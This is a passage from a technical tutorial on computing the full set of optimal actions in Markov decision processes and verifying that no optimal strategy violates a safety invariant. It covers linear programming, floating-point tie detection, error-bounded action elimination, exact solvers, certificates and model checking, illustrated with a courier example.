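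subject to V(s) ≥ sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ], for every s and every a available in s

If V satisfies all the constraints, a Bellman update can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The same is true of every further update, and the updates converge to V*, so V is at least V* in every state. Since V* itself satisfies the constraints and the weights w(s) are positive, V* is the unique minimum.

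At V = V*, the right-hand side of each constraint is Q*(s, a), and the gap between the two sides is the loss. A constraint is *tight* if this gap is zero, so the tight constraints give all the optimal actions, and a state with two or more of them has a tie. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) uses a closely related program and builds an optimal strategy by picking one tight constraint in each state, while keeping all the tight constraints gives Opt.

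The weights must be positive in every state. Milani Fard and Pineau write them as an initial distribution, which for the courier would put weight 1 on the start and 0 on every other state. In the building where a delivery earns 10 from the corridor but only 5 from the laboratory, the start is worth 9 and the laboratory 5. With no weight on the laboratory, its value does not affect the objective, so V(laboratory) = 10 is as good a solution as 5. If the program returns 10, the constraint for entering the laboratory becomes 9 ≥ 0.9 × 10, which is tight. An engineer who relied on that tight constraint would wrongly conclude that some optimal courier enters the laboratory.

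The linear program for V* has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Its unknowns x(s, a) are the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s, with an occurrence at step t counting only γᵗ. The dual maximises the total reward from these actions. Its constraints require the flow out of each state s, which is the sum of x(s, a) over all actions a, to equal the state's weight w(s) plus γ times the flow that transitions carry into s.

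By complementary slackness, x(s, a) times the loss of a in s is zero at the optimum for every state s and action a, so any action with positive flow has zero loss. Conversely, as Guo and Laurière point out, any feasible flow that uses only optimal actions is optimal. This is the central theorem stated for flows instead of histories.

An action with zero loss may still have zero flow. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, ends at a corner of the set of feasible solutions, and *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* notes that the corners correspond to single strategies. One corner sends all the flow from the courier's start to the corridor, and another sends it all to the laboratory. Dividing the flow equally is just as good, but the simplex method does not return that solution because it lies between the corners. A user who reads the strategy off a corner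 therefore finds only one action from each tie. The other action can be found in the program for V*, where its constraint is tight even though the action has no flow.

In continuous systems too, one optimal solution does not necessarily show how the others behave. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) proves that an optimal flow in such a system uses only optimal actions, except possibly in a set of states that the system visits with probability zero. A deterministic strategy can achieve the same optimal cost, but it need not reproduce the behaviour of other optimal solutions over time.

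### The last pass of policy iteration

Policy iteration stops when no action is strictly better than the one the current strategy takes. The current strategy is then optimal, and its values are exactly V*. One more pass over the actions gives Opt.

This pass takes very little extra computation, because the program has already calculated the numbers it needs. For a courier that currently takes the corridor, they are 9 for the corridor, 9 for the laboratory and 8.1 for waiting. Checking for equal values instead of higher ones adds the laboratory to Opt. This check should come after the last round, since the numbers in earlier rounds are for a strategy that may not be optimal.

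*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats this extra work as a separate step in a harder setting, where the transition probabilities are uncertain. Its update selects one maximising action in each state. To find all of them, it gives each action a marker z and requires z to be at least 1 − gap/ε, where the gap is the action's distance from the best value and ε is at most the smallest positive gap. Actions with no gap then need z = 1 and all others can have z = 0, so minimising the sum of the markers identifies exactly the maximising actions. The construction needs ε because linear constraints cannot directly express whether two values are equal.

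### Deadlines give one set per time step

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Backward induction starts with the last step, where the value of an action is its expected reward, and works towards the first. At each earlier step, it computes Q* from the values at the next step. It keeps every maximising action at each step. The total reward is a finite sum, so discounting is optional.

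Suppose the courier has four steps and its rewards are not discounted:

| Steps left | Best value at the start state | Optimal actions there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | corridor, laboratory, wait |
| 3 | 10 | corridor, laboratory, wait |
| 2 | 10 | corridor, laboratory |
| 1 | 0 | corridor, laboratory, wait |

The courier needs two steps to deliver, so it can wait without losing reward until only two steps are left. With one step left, it can no longer earn any reward, so all three actions have value zero.

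The optimal actions in a state can depend on how many steps are left, so a single set for all times would be wrong. If the set included every action that is optimal at some time, the courier could wait with two steps left and miss the delivery. If it included only actions that are optimal at every time, it would exclude the optimal strategies that wait first. Song and Marrero handle deadlines by adding the step number to each state and creating a final state that the process never leaves. "At the start with two steps left" and "at the start with one step left" then become different states, and the theory for endless processes applies.

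The last row also shows a hazard for safety checks, because once an agent can earn nothing more, all its actions are optimal, including those that lead to forbidden states. In the original model, the courier cannot move after delivery. If it could, an optimal courier might deliver through the corridor and then enter the laboratory, even if delivering from the laboratory earned nothing.

### Rewards that depend on the past

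The model needs more states when the reward depends on something that the current state and action do not determine, because V*(s) then has no single value. Strategies with memory do not require extra states, because the theorem already covers them.

One common way to describe such a reward is a *reward machine*, an automaton with finitely many modes. Events in the process move it between modes, and its current mode determines which rewards the agent receives. Skalse and Abate mention it as Icarte and colleagues' way of handling tasks that ordinary rewards cannot express. To find the optimal actions, one forms the product of the MDP and the machine, whose states are pairs (s, u) of an MDP state s and a machine mode u. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the step moves the machine from u to u′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward for the step is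 the one the machine assigns to it in mode u. The product is an ordinary MDP, so the three-step procedure applies to it unchanged.

Imagine a courier in a hall, with a mailroom one step away on one side and a delivery desk one step away on the other. It picks up a parcel on entering the mailroom. Reaching the desk with the parcel earns 10 and ends the run, while reaching it without the parcel earns nothing. From the mailroom, or from the desk if the run has not ended, the only way is back to the hall. The machine has two modes, "empty-handed" and "carrying". With γ = 0.9 the values in the hall are:

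| State of the product | Q* of going to the mailroom | Q* of going to the desk | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, empty-handed | 8.1 | 6.561 | mailroom |
| hall, carrying | 8.1 | 10 | desk |

A multi-strategy with only one entry for the hall would have to allow both directions to cover the optimal behaviour, so it would also allow a courier to walk between the hall and the desk forever without a parcel.

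Sometimes the modes do not affect which actions are optimal, and Opt can go back to one entry per original state. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an exact condition for dropping an input from a decision system. Any two situations that differ only in that input must have the same full set of optimal actions, including ties. Sharing one optimal action is not enough. If the corridor and the laboratory are both optimal in one mode but only the corridor is optimal in another, choosing the corridor is correct in both, but a merged entry would either omit the laboratory where it is optimal or allow it where it is not.

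Leaving out the memory and solving the smaller model can also fail without warning. In an example by Simas, a vehicle has two sensors. When the first sensor's reading is fixed, the second's determines whether braking scores 4 and steering 0, or braking scores 0 and steering 2. If the model omits the second sensor and both situations are equally likely, braking averages 2 and steering 1. The calculation then gives braking as the only optimal action, even though steering is better in the second situation.

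A safety invariant can also depend on the past. For example, "never enter the laboratory while carrying a parcel" forbids only some visits to the laboratory. The same product adds the relevant history to the state, so the forbidden states become pairs such as "laboratory, carrying".

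## Telling exact ties from near-ties on a computer

An action belongs in Opt(s) if its Q* equals V*(s). Most programs compute both numbers only approximately, because they round every calculation and stop value iteration early. These errors can make tied actions seem to differ in value or unequal actions seem tied.

### Two mistakes with unequal costs

If a program drops an optimal action, the safety check misses every strategy that uses it. When that action leads to the laboratory, the check can report that all optimal strategies are safe when some are not, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. Keeping a non-optimal action makes the check cover too many strategies, which at worst causes a false alarm that takes an engineer some time to investigate. If the computation can't settle whether an action is optimal, the program should therefore keep it.

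Testing floating-point numbers for equality can do the opposite. Suppose the courier has two steps and there is no discounting. The corridor route pays 0.1 on entering the corridor and 0.2 on delivery. The laboratory route pays nothing on entry and 0.3 on delivery. Both routes are worth 0.3, so they tie at the start.

Computers usually store such numbers in double precision, which can represent only fractions whose denominator is a power of two. None of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 is such a fraction, so the computer rounds each to the nearest number it can store. Adding the stored 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ more than the stored 0.3. The program takes the larger number as the value of the start, so it treats the forbidden route through the laboratory as suboptimal and deletes it. The safety check then passes, although an optimal courier may go through the laboratory. If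 the two routes swapped payments, the program would delete the corridor route and report that every optimal courier enters the laboratory.

Switching to exact arithmetic after loading the model's numbers as floating-point values does not help, because the stored 0.1 and 0.2 add up to more than the stored 0.3 even without rounding. An exact solver has to read the model's "0.1" as 1/10.

A common fix is to treat two values as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance, such as 10⁻⁹. This would detect the tie in this example, but it can miss a tie between values from a run of value iteration that stopped early, because their errors can be much larger. A safe tolerance has to be derived from a bound on the error.

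### Deleting only what the bounds exclude

Suppose a program has two tables, L and U, with L(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ U(s) in every state. It can compute an optimistic value for each action from U:

Q_U(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ U(s′) ]

Since U is never below V*, Q_U(s, a) is never below Q*(s, a). If Q_U(s, a) is less than L(s), then

Q*(s, a) ≤ Q_U(s, a) < L(s) ≤ V*(s)

and the action cannot be optimal. The program deletes actions that meet this condition and keeps all others.

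Researchers have mostly used this rule, known as action elimination, to save computing time. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) states it for costs instead of rewards, credits it to Bertsekas, and uses it to discard actions while a planner is still running. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) applies it to a learner that estimates its bounds from experience. It also proves that the surviving actions include every optimal one as long as the bounds are valid, which is the property a safety check needs.

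In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step forever and ties with the corridor, value iteration gives a valid L when it starts from estimates of 0 and a valid U when it starts from estimates of 20. After 22 sweeps, U(start) is 9.985, so waiting is worth at most 0.9 × 9.985 = 8.986. L(start) is already 9, so the program can delete waiting. The optimistic value of going to the laboratory never falls below 9, so the program keeps that action.

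Many programs keep only one table V, with a bound e on its error in any state. Each action's estimated value is then within γe of its Q*, because the error enters only through the next state's value, which is multiplied by γ. Two actions in the same state can have errors in opposite directions, so the estimated difference between them can be wrong by up to 2γe. The program should therefore delete an action only if its estimate is more than 2γe below the best estimate in that state.

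The last sweep of value iteration provides e. Suppose the table was at most D away from V* before that sweep. The sweep brings it to within γD, so it must have changed some estimate by at least (1 − γ)D. If it changed no estimate by more than δ, then D is at most δ/(1 − γ), and the error after the sweep is at most

e = γδ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and a last change of 10⁻⁶, e is 19 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The deletion threshold is 2 × 0.95 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. This threshold is about 36 times the last change, and with γ = 0.99 it would be about 196 times.

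Using the stopping threshold as the tolerance can miss an exact tie. In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.9, value iteration from 0 stops with the laboratory's computed value 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ below the corridor's, although the two are tied. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶, equal to the stopping threshold, would exclude the laboratory, while the correct tolerance of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ keeps it.

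If rounding inside the sweep changes each new estimate by at most ρ, the error bound e grows by ρ/(1 − γ). For values around 10 in double precision, ρ is typically near 10⁻¹⁵, which is negligible compared with a change of 10⁻⁶ in the last sweep.

Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar lemma. They compare an action's estimate with V(s) instead of the best estimate in the state, and show that no optimal strategy uses an action whose estimate is more than (1 + γ)e below V(s). In the example with γ = 0.95, their threshold is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly larger because V(s) can be wrong by up to e, while a freshly computed action value can be wrong by at most γe.

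### What a pass and a failure mean

The surviving actions include all of Opt, so every optimal strategy uses only surviving actions in the states it reaches. If no strategy built from surviving actions can enter a forbidden state, no optimal strategy can. A pass therefore proves safety, even if some surviving actions are not optimal.

The check can fail even when every optimal strategy satisfies the invariant. Suppose delivery from the laboratory earns a reward of 9.99999 and delivery from the corridor earns 10. Going to the laboratory then loses 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the program may keep that action. If it does, the check fails, although every optimal courier takes the corridor. An action with a loss of d has an estimated gap of at least d − 2γe, so the program is certain to delete it once more sweeps have brought e below d/(4γ), which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ here.

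Sometimes the bounds prove a violation. If they exclude all but one action in a state, the remaining action must be optimal, because every state has at least one optimal action. In the building where the reward for delivery is 5 from the corridor and 10 from the laboratory, the bounds eventually exclude both the corridor and waiting, leaving only the laboratory. This proves the violation without exact arithmetic.

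Further computation cannot resolve an exact tie. If action a is optimal in state s, then Q_U(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) = V*(s) ≥ L(s) for every valid pair of bounds, however tight, so the program never deletes the action. The program also cannot conclude that the action is tied, because the same bounds would fit an action with a loss of 10⁻³⁰.

Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms*, describe a version of value iteration that filters out actions and stops when each state has only one left. The strategy it returns is exactly optimal, but if there is a tie, it never stops. More generally, Graur and colleagues observe that no known target accuracy, in terms of the problem's parameters, guarantees an exact solution. If all the inputs are fractions, a program can in principle round a close enough approximation to the exact answer. But Hartmanns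 and colleagues note that in undiscounted problems, getting that close can take exponentially many sweeps, which is too slow in practice.

### Bounds from a model checker

The error bound γδ/(1 − γ) is useless for the undiscounted probabilities that model checkers mostly compute, because 1 − γ is then zero. Model checkers' methods still apply to discounted rewards, because an engineer can rewrite a discounted problem as a reachability problem. The engineer scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and makes each step end the run with probability 1 − γ. A run that ends at a step with reward r ends in "success" with probability r and in "failure" otherwise. The probability of success is 1 − γ times the discounted value, so the optimal actions stay the same. For the original courier, with rewards divided by 10, this probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

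In reachability problems, an estimate can be well off even when the last sweep barely changed it. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, used PRISM and Storm to compute a probability whose true value is 0.75. With a precision of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, and a precision of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. The estimates rose so slowly that each sweep changed them very little. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, write that the stopping threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

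*Interval iteration* solves this by running value iteration twice, from below and from above, and stopping when the two results are close enough. The courier's tables that start at 0 and 20 are an example. For probabilities, 0 and 1 are always valid starting values. For discounted rewards, the smallest and largest possible reward, each divided by 1 − γ, are valid. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave an answer within 10⁻⁶ of the true value, but both model checkers needed about 300,000 iterations.

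Quatmann and Katoen's *sound value iteration* needs no starting bounds. For each state, it tracks the probability p of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability q that the run is still undecided after k steps. In a process without choices, suppose m is the highest probability of reaching the goal from any undecided state. For the state that attains this maximum, m is at most p + q × m, so m is at most p/(1 − q). The largest p/(1 − q) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on m, and the smallest is a lower bound on the lowest probability of reaching the goal. Each state's probability of reaching the goal lies between p plus q times the smallest ratio and p plus q times the largest. As k grows, q shrinks to zero and the bounds converge. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs and expected rewards, and report an average speed-up of about 20% on practical benchmarks.

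*Optimistic value iteration* guesses an upper bound and then checks it. Hartmanns and Kaminski first run ordinary value iteration, then raise every estimate a little and sweep again. If no entry goes up, the raised table is a valid upper bound, because further sweeps can only lower it towards the true values. In their worked example, the true probability is 0.5. When the estimate was 0.42, the method guessed 0.47, but the next sweep raised the guess to 0.476, disproving it. Some sweeps later, the estimate was 0.474 and the guess was 0.524. The next sweep lowered the guess to 0.519, confirming that 0.524 was an upper bound.

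With discounting, a large enough guess always succeeds, because raising every estimate by c raises the next sweep's result by only γc. If a sweep of the original table raises no entry by more than δ, then c = δ/(1 − γ) is enough. For γ = 0.95 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives c = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Rounding can spoil these guarantees by pushing a lower bound above the true value or an upper bound below it. Modern processors can round every result up or down, so a program can keep its bounds valid by rounding down when it computes L and up when it computes U. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, built such a program for reachability probabilities. Their correctness proof covers everything from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to the floating-point code, and every logical step was checked by the proof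 assistant Isabelle/HOL. When they put the code into the model checker mcsta, its speed was competitive with existing tools.

The published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a small omission that causes an error in only one of 78 benchmark models. An earlier implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards, in mcsta, diverges on some inputs. So a method that is sound in theory can still produce invalid bounds, which can make the check discard an optimal action.

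### Solving for the exact values

Confirming a tie requires exact values. Floating-point arithmetic is still useful for finding a good strategy quickly, and rational arithmetic can then check it:

1. Run value iteration in floating point and read off a strategy.
2. Write one linear equation per state for the value of that strategy, and solve the equations using fractions.
3. Use the solution to compute the value of every action, again in fractions. If an action is worth more than the strategy's own value in that state, switch to it and return to step 2.
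4. If there is no such action, the solution satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is therefore V*. The optimal actions are those whose value equals it exactly.

In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step, the laboratory's value satisfies V = 1 + (9/10)V, so V is exactly 10. Suppose the strategy guessed using floating-point arithmetic takes the corridor, which gives the start a value of 9. Going to the laboratory also gives (9/10) × 10 = 9. No action improves on the guessed strategy, so the values are correct and the tie is exact.

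The guess needs no guarantee, because a bad one only adds rounds. The procedure must end because each round strictly improves the strategy and there are finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies. This is policy iteration with a warm start and exact evaluation. If the program has already used valid bounds to delete some actions, it can solve the smaller remaining MDP, which has the same V*.

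Storm works in a similar way when a user asks for rational arithmetic. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, it splits the model into parts and combines policy iteration with an exact solver for linear equations. They also describe *rational search*, which takes the floating-point result of value iteration, finds a nearby fraction and checks whether it is the exact solution. If not, it continues iterating and tries again. They warn that both methods are slow on large models because unlimited-precision arithmetic takes a lot of computation.

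Graur and colleagues' algorithm finds an exact solution by repeatedly picking a strategy, computing approximate values and discarding every action that their lemma rules out. To show that the algorithm makes progress, they prove that a strategy whose value falls short of V* by η in some state includes an action that loses at least (1 − γ)η. The courier that always waits falls short by 9 at the start, and each wait loses 0.9, which equals the bound (1 − 0.9) × 9. Values accurate to within 0.23 are enough to discard waiting.

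The algorithm stops when it can discard no more actions, and the last strategy it picked is then optimal. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Picking the strategy at random reduces the expected number of rounds to roughly the number of states, apart from logarithmic factors. The remaining actions include all the optimal ones but may include others, so to find the ties, a program still has to evaluate the final strategy exactly and compare all the actions, as in steps 2 to 4.

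### How existing solvers perform

Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but their floating-point implementations can return wrong values, so finding ties with them still requires this extra work. Hartmanns and colleagues tested them on the MDP with two chains of n states that misled value iteration, where the correct answer is 2/3. For large enough n, every floating-point solver they tried returned about 1/2. The commercial solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and COPT were correct only up to n = 18. Storm's policy iteration was correct up to n = 20, and SoPlex, the best of the linear programming solvers, up to n = 34. Storm's exact engine gave the right answer but took longer.

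This happens because a linear programming solver accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS were correct up to n = 12 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and up to n = 28 with 10⁻⁹. Every tolerance failed for some n, so no single setting is safe for all models.

Policy iteration has a related weakness if it evaluates strategies only approximately. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. One succeeds with probability 0.1. The other leads to a state from which the agent usually returns to the start, but occasionally succeeds or fails with equal probability, so repeating this action eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. An algorithm that starts with the worse action compares always taking it with taking the better action once first. This improves the probability of success by only 0.4 times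 the small probability of not returning. A larger evaluation error can hide the improvement, and the algorithm then stops at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

These examples have no discounting. A discount factor well below 1 rules out errors of that size and allows a simple test that works for any solver. The test runs one Bellman sweep on the table the solver returns and records the largest change, δ. By a standard bound that Graur and colleagues use, the table is within δ/(1 − γ) of V*. With γ = 0.95, a change of 10⁻⁶ means an error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. This bound can go directly into the deletion rule, however the solver defines its own tolerance.

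Hartmanns and colleagues also compared the methods on 80 more varied benchmarks, with a limit of 15 minutes for each:

| Method | Arithmetic | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration (Storm) | floating point | 74 | 5 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | floating point | 77 | 0 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | floating point | 77 | 0 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | floating point | 47 | 1 |
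| Policy iteration with exact equations (Storm) | rational | 50 | 0 |
| Rational search (Storm) | rational | 25 | 0 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex's exact mode (Storm) | rational | 10 | 0 |
| Linear programming with Z3 (Storm) | rational | 1 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the method gave no answer within the time and memory limits. The comparison is not quite even, because the figure for policy iteration uses a version that splits the model into parts. Without splitting, policy iteration solved 27.

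Exact arithmetic therefore takes more computation but is often practical. Policy iteration solved more benchmarks with an exact equation solver than with a comparable floating-point one. Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may have caused needless changes of strategy. Choosing the initial strategy by value iteration, as in step 1 of the procedure above, let policy iteration solve still more benchmarks.

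The "correct" column is little help in judging how well a method detects ties, because Hartmanns and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it differed from a known reference value by more than one part in a thousand. An answer can pass that test with an error far larger than the difference in value between two actions. Errors also depend on the implementation. Interval iteration produced none in Storm but 12 in mcsta, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in a preprocessing step.

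### Certificates that a simpler program can check

Even an exact solver can contain bugs, so it can also output a certificate, which lets a separate, much simpler program confirm the result. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, designed certificates whose main part is a table of values. The table is an upper bound on the true values if a Bellman sweep raises no entry, and a lower bound if a sweep lowers no entry. Without discounting, confirming the lower bound sometimes requires a further table to show that the agent makes progress towards its goal. With discounting, the values alone are enough because the Bellman equation has only one solution.

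If a sweep leaves a table unchanged, the table is both an upper and a lower bound, so it is exact. Exact policy iteration already produces such a table. For the original courier, one sweep done in fractions confirms the values and shows that the corridor and the laboratory are tied.

Floating-point methods can also produce certificates, because every floating-point number is a fraction that a checker can handle exactly. These certificates prove only bounds, which a program can use to delete actions but not to confirm ties. Ordinary interval iteration often failed to produce valid certificates because rounding moved some entries the wrong way. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the problem by rounding in the safe direction and mixing part of each old estimate into the new one. The best version mixed in 5% of the old estimate.

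They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems with exact policy iteration, this version of interval iteration, or both. Producing a certificate usually at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration, and multiplied that of interval iteration by about 1.5 to 4. They also wrote a checker and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. Running the checker as well roughly doubled the total time for exact policy iteration on the problems that still finished. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

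The proof does not cover the software that turns a model description into an MDP. If that software stored the courier's rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision, rounding would break the tie before the MDP reached the checker. The checker could then correctly confirm that the corridor is the only optimal route in that MDP, even though the engineer's model has two optimal routes.

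## Model-checking the restricted process

Suppose rewards are discounted, with γ above 0, and a program has computed Opt(s), the exact set of optimal actions in each state s. Checking the safety invariant then takes little more computation. The program deletes all other actions and searches for a path from the start state to a forbidden state. The check passes if there is no such path. If the program also kept nearly tied actions that it could not rule out as optimal, a pass is still valid, but a failure may be a false alarm.

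### The search and why it is exact

The check has four steps:

1. In every state s, delete each action that is not in Opt(s). Every state keeps at least one action, so the result is again an MDP, the restricted MDP.
2. Draw an edge from s to s′ if some remaining action in s leads to s′ with positive probability.
3. Follow the edges from the initial state, visiting the nearest states first. For each new state, record the state and action that led to it.
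4. If the search reaches a forbidden state, report a violation. If it runs out of new states first, report that every optimal strategy is safe.

For the courier, step 1 deletes the waiting action and keeps both routes. The search then reaches the laboratory in one step and reports a violation. If delivery from the laboratory earns only 5, step 1 also deletes the action that leads there. The laboratory is still a state of the restricted MDP, but no edge leads to it, so the check passes.

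The check never misses a violation, because every violation occurs after finitely many steps. Suppose some optimal strategy enters a forbidden state with positive probability. That probability is a sum over the finite histories that end with a first visit to a forbidden state, so at least one such history has positive probability. Every action and transition in this history must then have positive probability. An optimal strategy gives positive probability only to optimal actions, so the whole history is a path in the graph, and the search will find a forbidden state.

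The check also reports only violations that some optimal strategy can commit. If the search reaches a forbidden state, its records give a path to that state on which no state repeats. Because no state repeats, a memoryless deterministic strategy can take the path's action in each state along the path and any optimal action elsewhere. This strategy is optimal because it uses only optimal actions, and its probability of following the path is the product of the path's transition probabilities, which is positive. So if any optimal strategy can enter a forbidden state, even one that uses memory or randomness, some memoryless deterministic optimal strategy can too.

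Deleting actions takes one pass over the MDP, and the search examines each remaining transition at most once. The running time is therefore proportional to the number of transitions, no matter how many optimal strategies there are.

The graph search checks only whether a probability is zero, so it is good at finding rare violations. Suppose an agent enters a forbidden state only after 20 steps in a row that each succeed with probability 0.1, and any failure takes it to a safe final state. The probability of a violation is 10⁻²⁰, but the graph search still finds the path. Value iteration misses it if the estimates start at 0 and the stopping threshold is 10⁻⁶. Each sweep extends the nonzero estimates back by one state and changes the estimates by a tenth as much as the sweep before. It therefore stops within seven sweeps, while its estimate for the start state is still exactly 0.

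### How likely a violation is

A yes-or-no answer treats a courier that always goes through the laboratory like one that strays into it once in a million runs. To tell them apart, an engineer can run a probabilistic model checker on the restricted MDP. Every strategy there is optimal, and every optimal strategy of the original MDP has the same runs as one of them. The queries `Pmin=? [ F "forbidden" ]` and `Pmax=? [ F "forbidden" ]` therefore give the smallest and largest probability of a violation over all optimal strategies. There are three possible verdicts:

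- *Every optimal strategy is safe* if the largest probability is 0.
- *No optimal strategy is safe* if the smallest probability is above 0. Changing how the solver breaks ties cannot help.
- *Safety depends on tie-breaking* if the smallest probability is 0 and the largest is above 0.

The original courier gets the third verdict, with a smallest probability of 0 and a largest of 1. In another building, the courier can take the stairs, which lead to the corridor, or a lift, which opens into the laboratory with probability 0.2 and into the corridor otherwise. A delivery earns 10 from either place, so the stairs and the lift are both worth 9. The smallest probability of entering the laboratory under an optimal strategy is 0 and the largest is 0.2, so safety again depends on tie-breaking. If the stairs also led to the laboratory with probability 0.05, the smallest probability would rise to 0.05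 and no optimal strategy would be safe.

The courier can attain any probability between the two extremes with an optimal strategy, by choosing at random at the start which of the two extreme strategies to follow. With the door open, choosing with a fair coin gives a probability of 0.125.

When a safety rule tolerates a small risk, the largest probability of breaking it under any optimal strategy must be within the limit. According to the *Properties* page of Storm's documentation, Storm maximises over strategies when a query sets an upper limit on a probability. On the restricted MDP, `P<=0.01 [ F "forbidden" ]` therefore holds only if every optimal strategy keeps the risk to 1% or less.

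A graph search can also decide whether the smallest probability is above 0. The program starts with the set of forbidden states and keeps adding any state where every remaining action has some chance of leading into the set. If it adds the start, no optimal strategy is safe, because the agent has a positive chance of entering a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps whatever it does. Every state left outside the set has an action whose outcomes all lie outside too, so if the start is outside, a strategy that takes these actions never enters a forbidden state. The courier's start stays outside when the door is closed, because taking the stairs cannot lead into the set. When the door is open, both actions can lead into the set, so the program adds the start.

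### From a failed check to a counterexample

When the check fails, an engineer will want to see a strategy that earns the full reward and breaks the rule. The search has already recorded most of it:

1. Trace the path back from the forbidden state to the start.
2. List each state on the path that has more than one optimal action, along with the action that the path takes there. These are the ties that have to break the wrong way.
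3. Complete the path to a full strategy by choosing any optimal action in every other state, for example the solver's own choice.
4. Compute the value of this strategy and its probability of entering a forbidden state in the original MDP. The value should equal V*(start), and the probability should be above 0.

The courier's path is a single step from the start to the laboratory, and a strategy follows it by choosing that step over an equally good one. This strategy earns the optimal value of 9 and enters the laboratory with probability 1. Step 3 matters even though the path ends at the laboratory, because the courier earns its reward only by delivering the parcel afterwards.

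Step 4 does not rely on the deletions or the search, so it can expose mistakes in either. If the check passes, the program can instead output, as evidence, the table of V* and the set R of states that the search visited. A separate checker then confirms that the table solves the Bellman equation, that R contains the start and no forbidden state, and that every action with zero loss in a state of R leads only to states of R. Together, these facts prove that no optimal strategy leaves R.

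Visiting the nearest states first gives a path with the fewest steps, but an engineer may prefer the path that depends on the fewest choices between tied actions. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds it if each action has weight 1 in a tied state and 0 elsewhere. In the building with twenty junctions, the path's total weight is 20. A total of 0 means that every optimal strategy follows the path with positive probability, so none is safe. The converse is false. With the door open, every path to the laboratory has a total weight of at least 1 because it begins with a choice between the stairs and the lift, yet neither choice is safe.

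If the rule allows a 1% risk, one path may not prove a violation, because the probabilities of many unlikely paths can add up to more than 1%. A better counterexample is the strategy with the largest probability of violating the invariant. Storm can also produce counterexamples made of several paths, using the options `-cex --cextype shortestpath` listed in its *Changelog*.

### Rules about the past

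Some rules forbid a sequence of events rather than a place. For example, a courier might make repeated trips from a depot. Each trip goes through either a workshop or a clean room, takes two steps and earns a reward of 1 on the return to the depot. The courier may use either room, but it must never enter the clean room after it has been in the workshop, because it would bring in dust.

A *monitor automaton* turns such a rule into a set of forbidden states by following the run and recording only what the rule depends on. The monitor for this rule has three modes. It starts in "clean" and moves to "dusty" when the courier enters the workshop. If the courier enters the clean room while the mode is "dusty", the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there.

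The program combines the MDP with the monitor the same way it does with a reward machine, producing pairs (s, m) of a state and a mode. The forbidden states are the pairs whose mode is "violated".

If the reward does not depend on the monitor's mode m, the optimal actions in a product state (s, m) are those in Opt(s). The probabilities of the next MDP state do not depend on m either, so giving each pair (s, m) the value V*(s) satisfies the product's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so these values are optimal, and the same actions attain them. A program can therefore solve the original MDP once, delete the non-optimal actions and generate pairs only as the search reaches them. The search takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions times the number of modes. If the reward also depends on the past, the program must first add the modes of the reward machine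 and solve that larger MDP.

In the example, going to either room is optimal from the depot, whose value is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The search finds the path depot, workshop, depot, clean room, which ends in the mode "violated". A deterministic strategy needs memory to follow this path because it must choose a different room on the second visit to the depot. The two memoryless deterministic optimal strategies each use only one room, and both are safe. Checking only these two strategies would therefore miss the violation, even though a courier that tosses a coin to choose a room before each trip breaks the rule with probability 1.

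The monitor should be deterministic. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses automata that may have several possible next modes, and lets the agent choose among them. The graph search would still be correct with such a monitor, but the computed maximum probability of a violation could be too low, because the agent may have to choose a mode before the random outcome that determines which mode is right.

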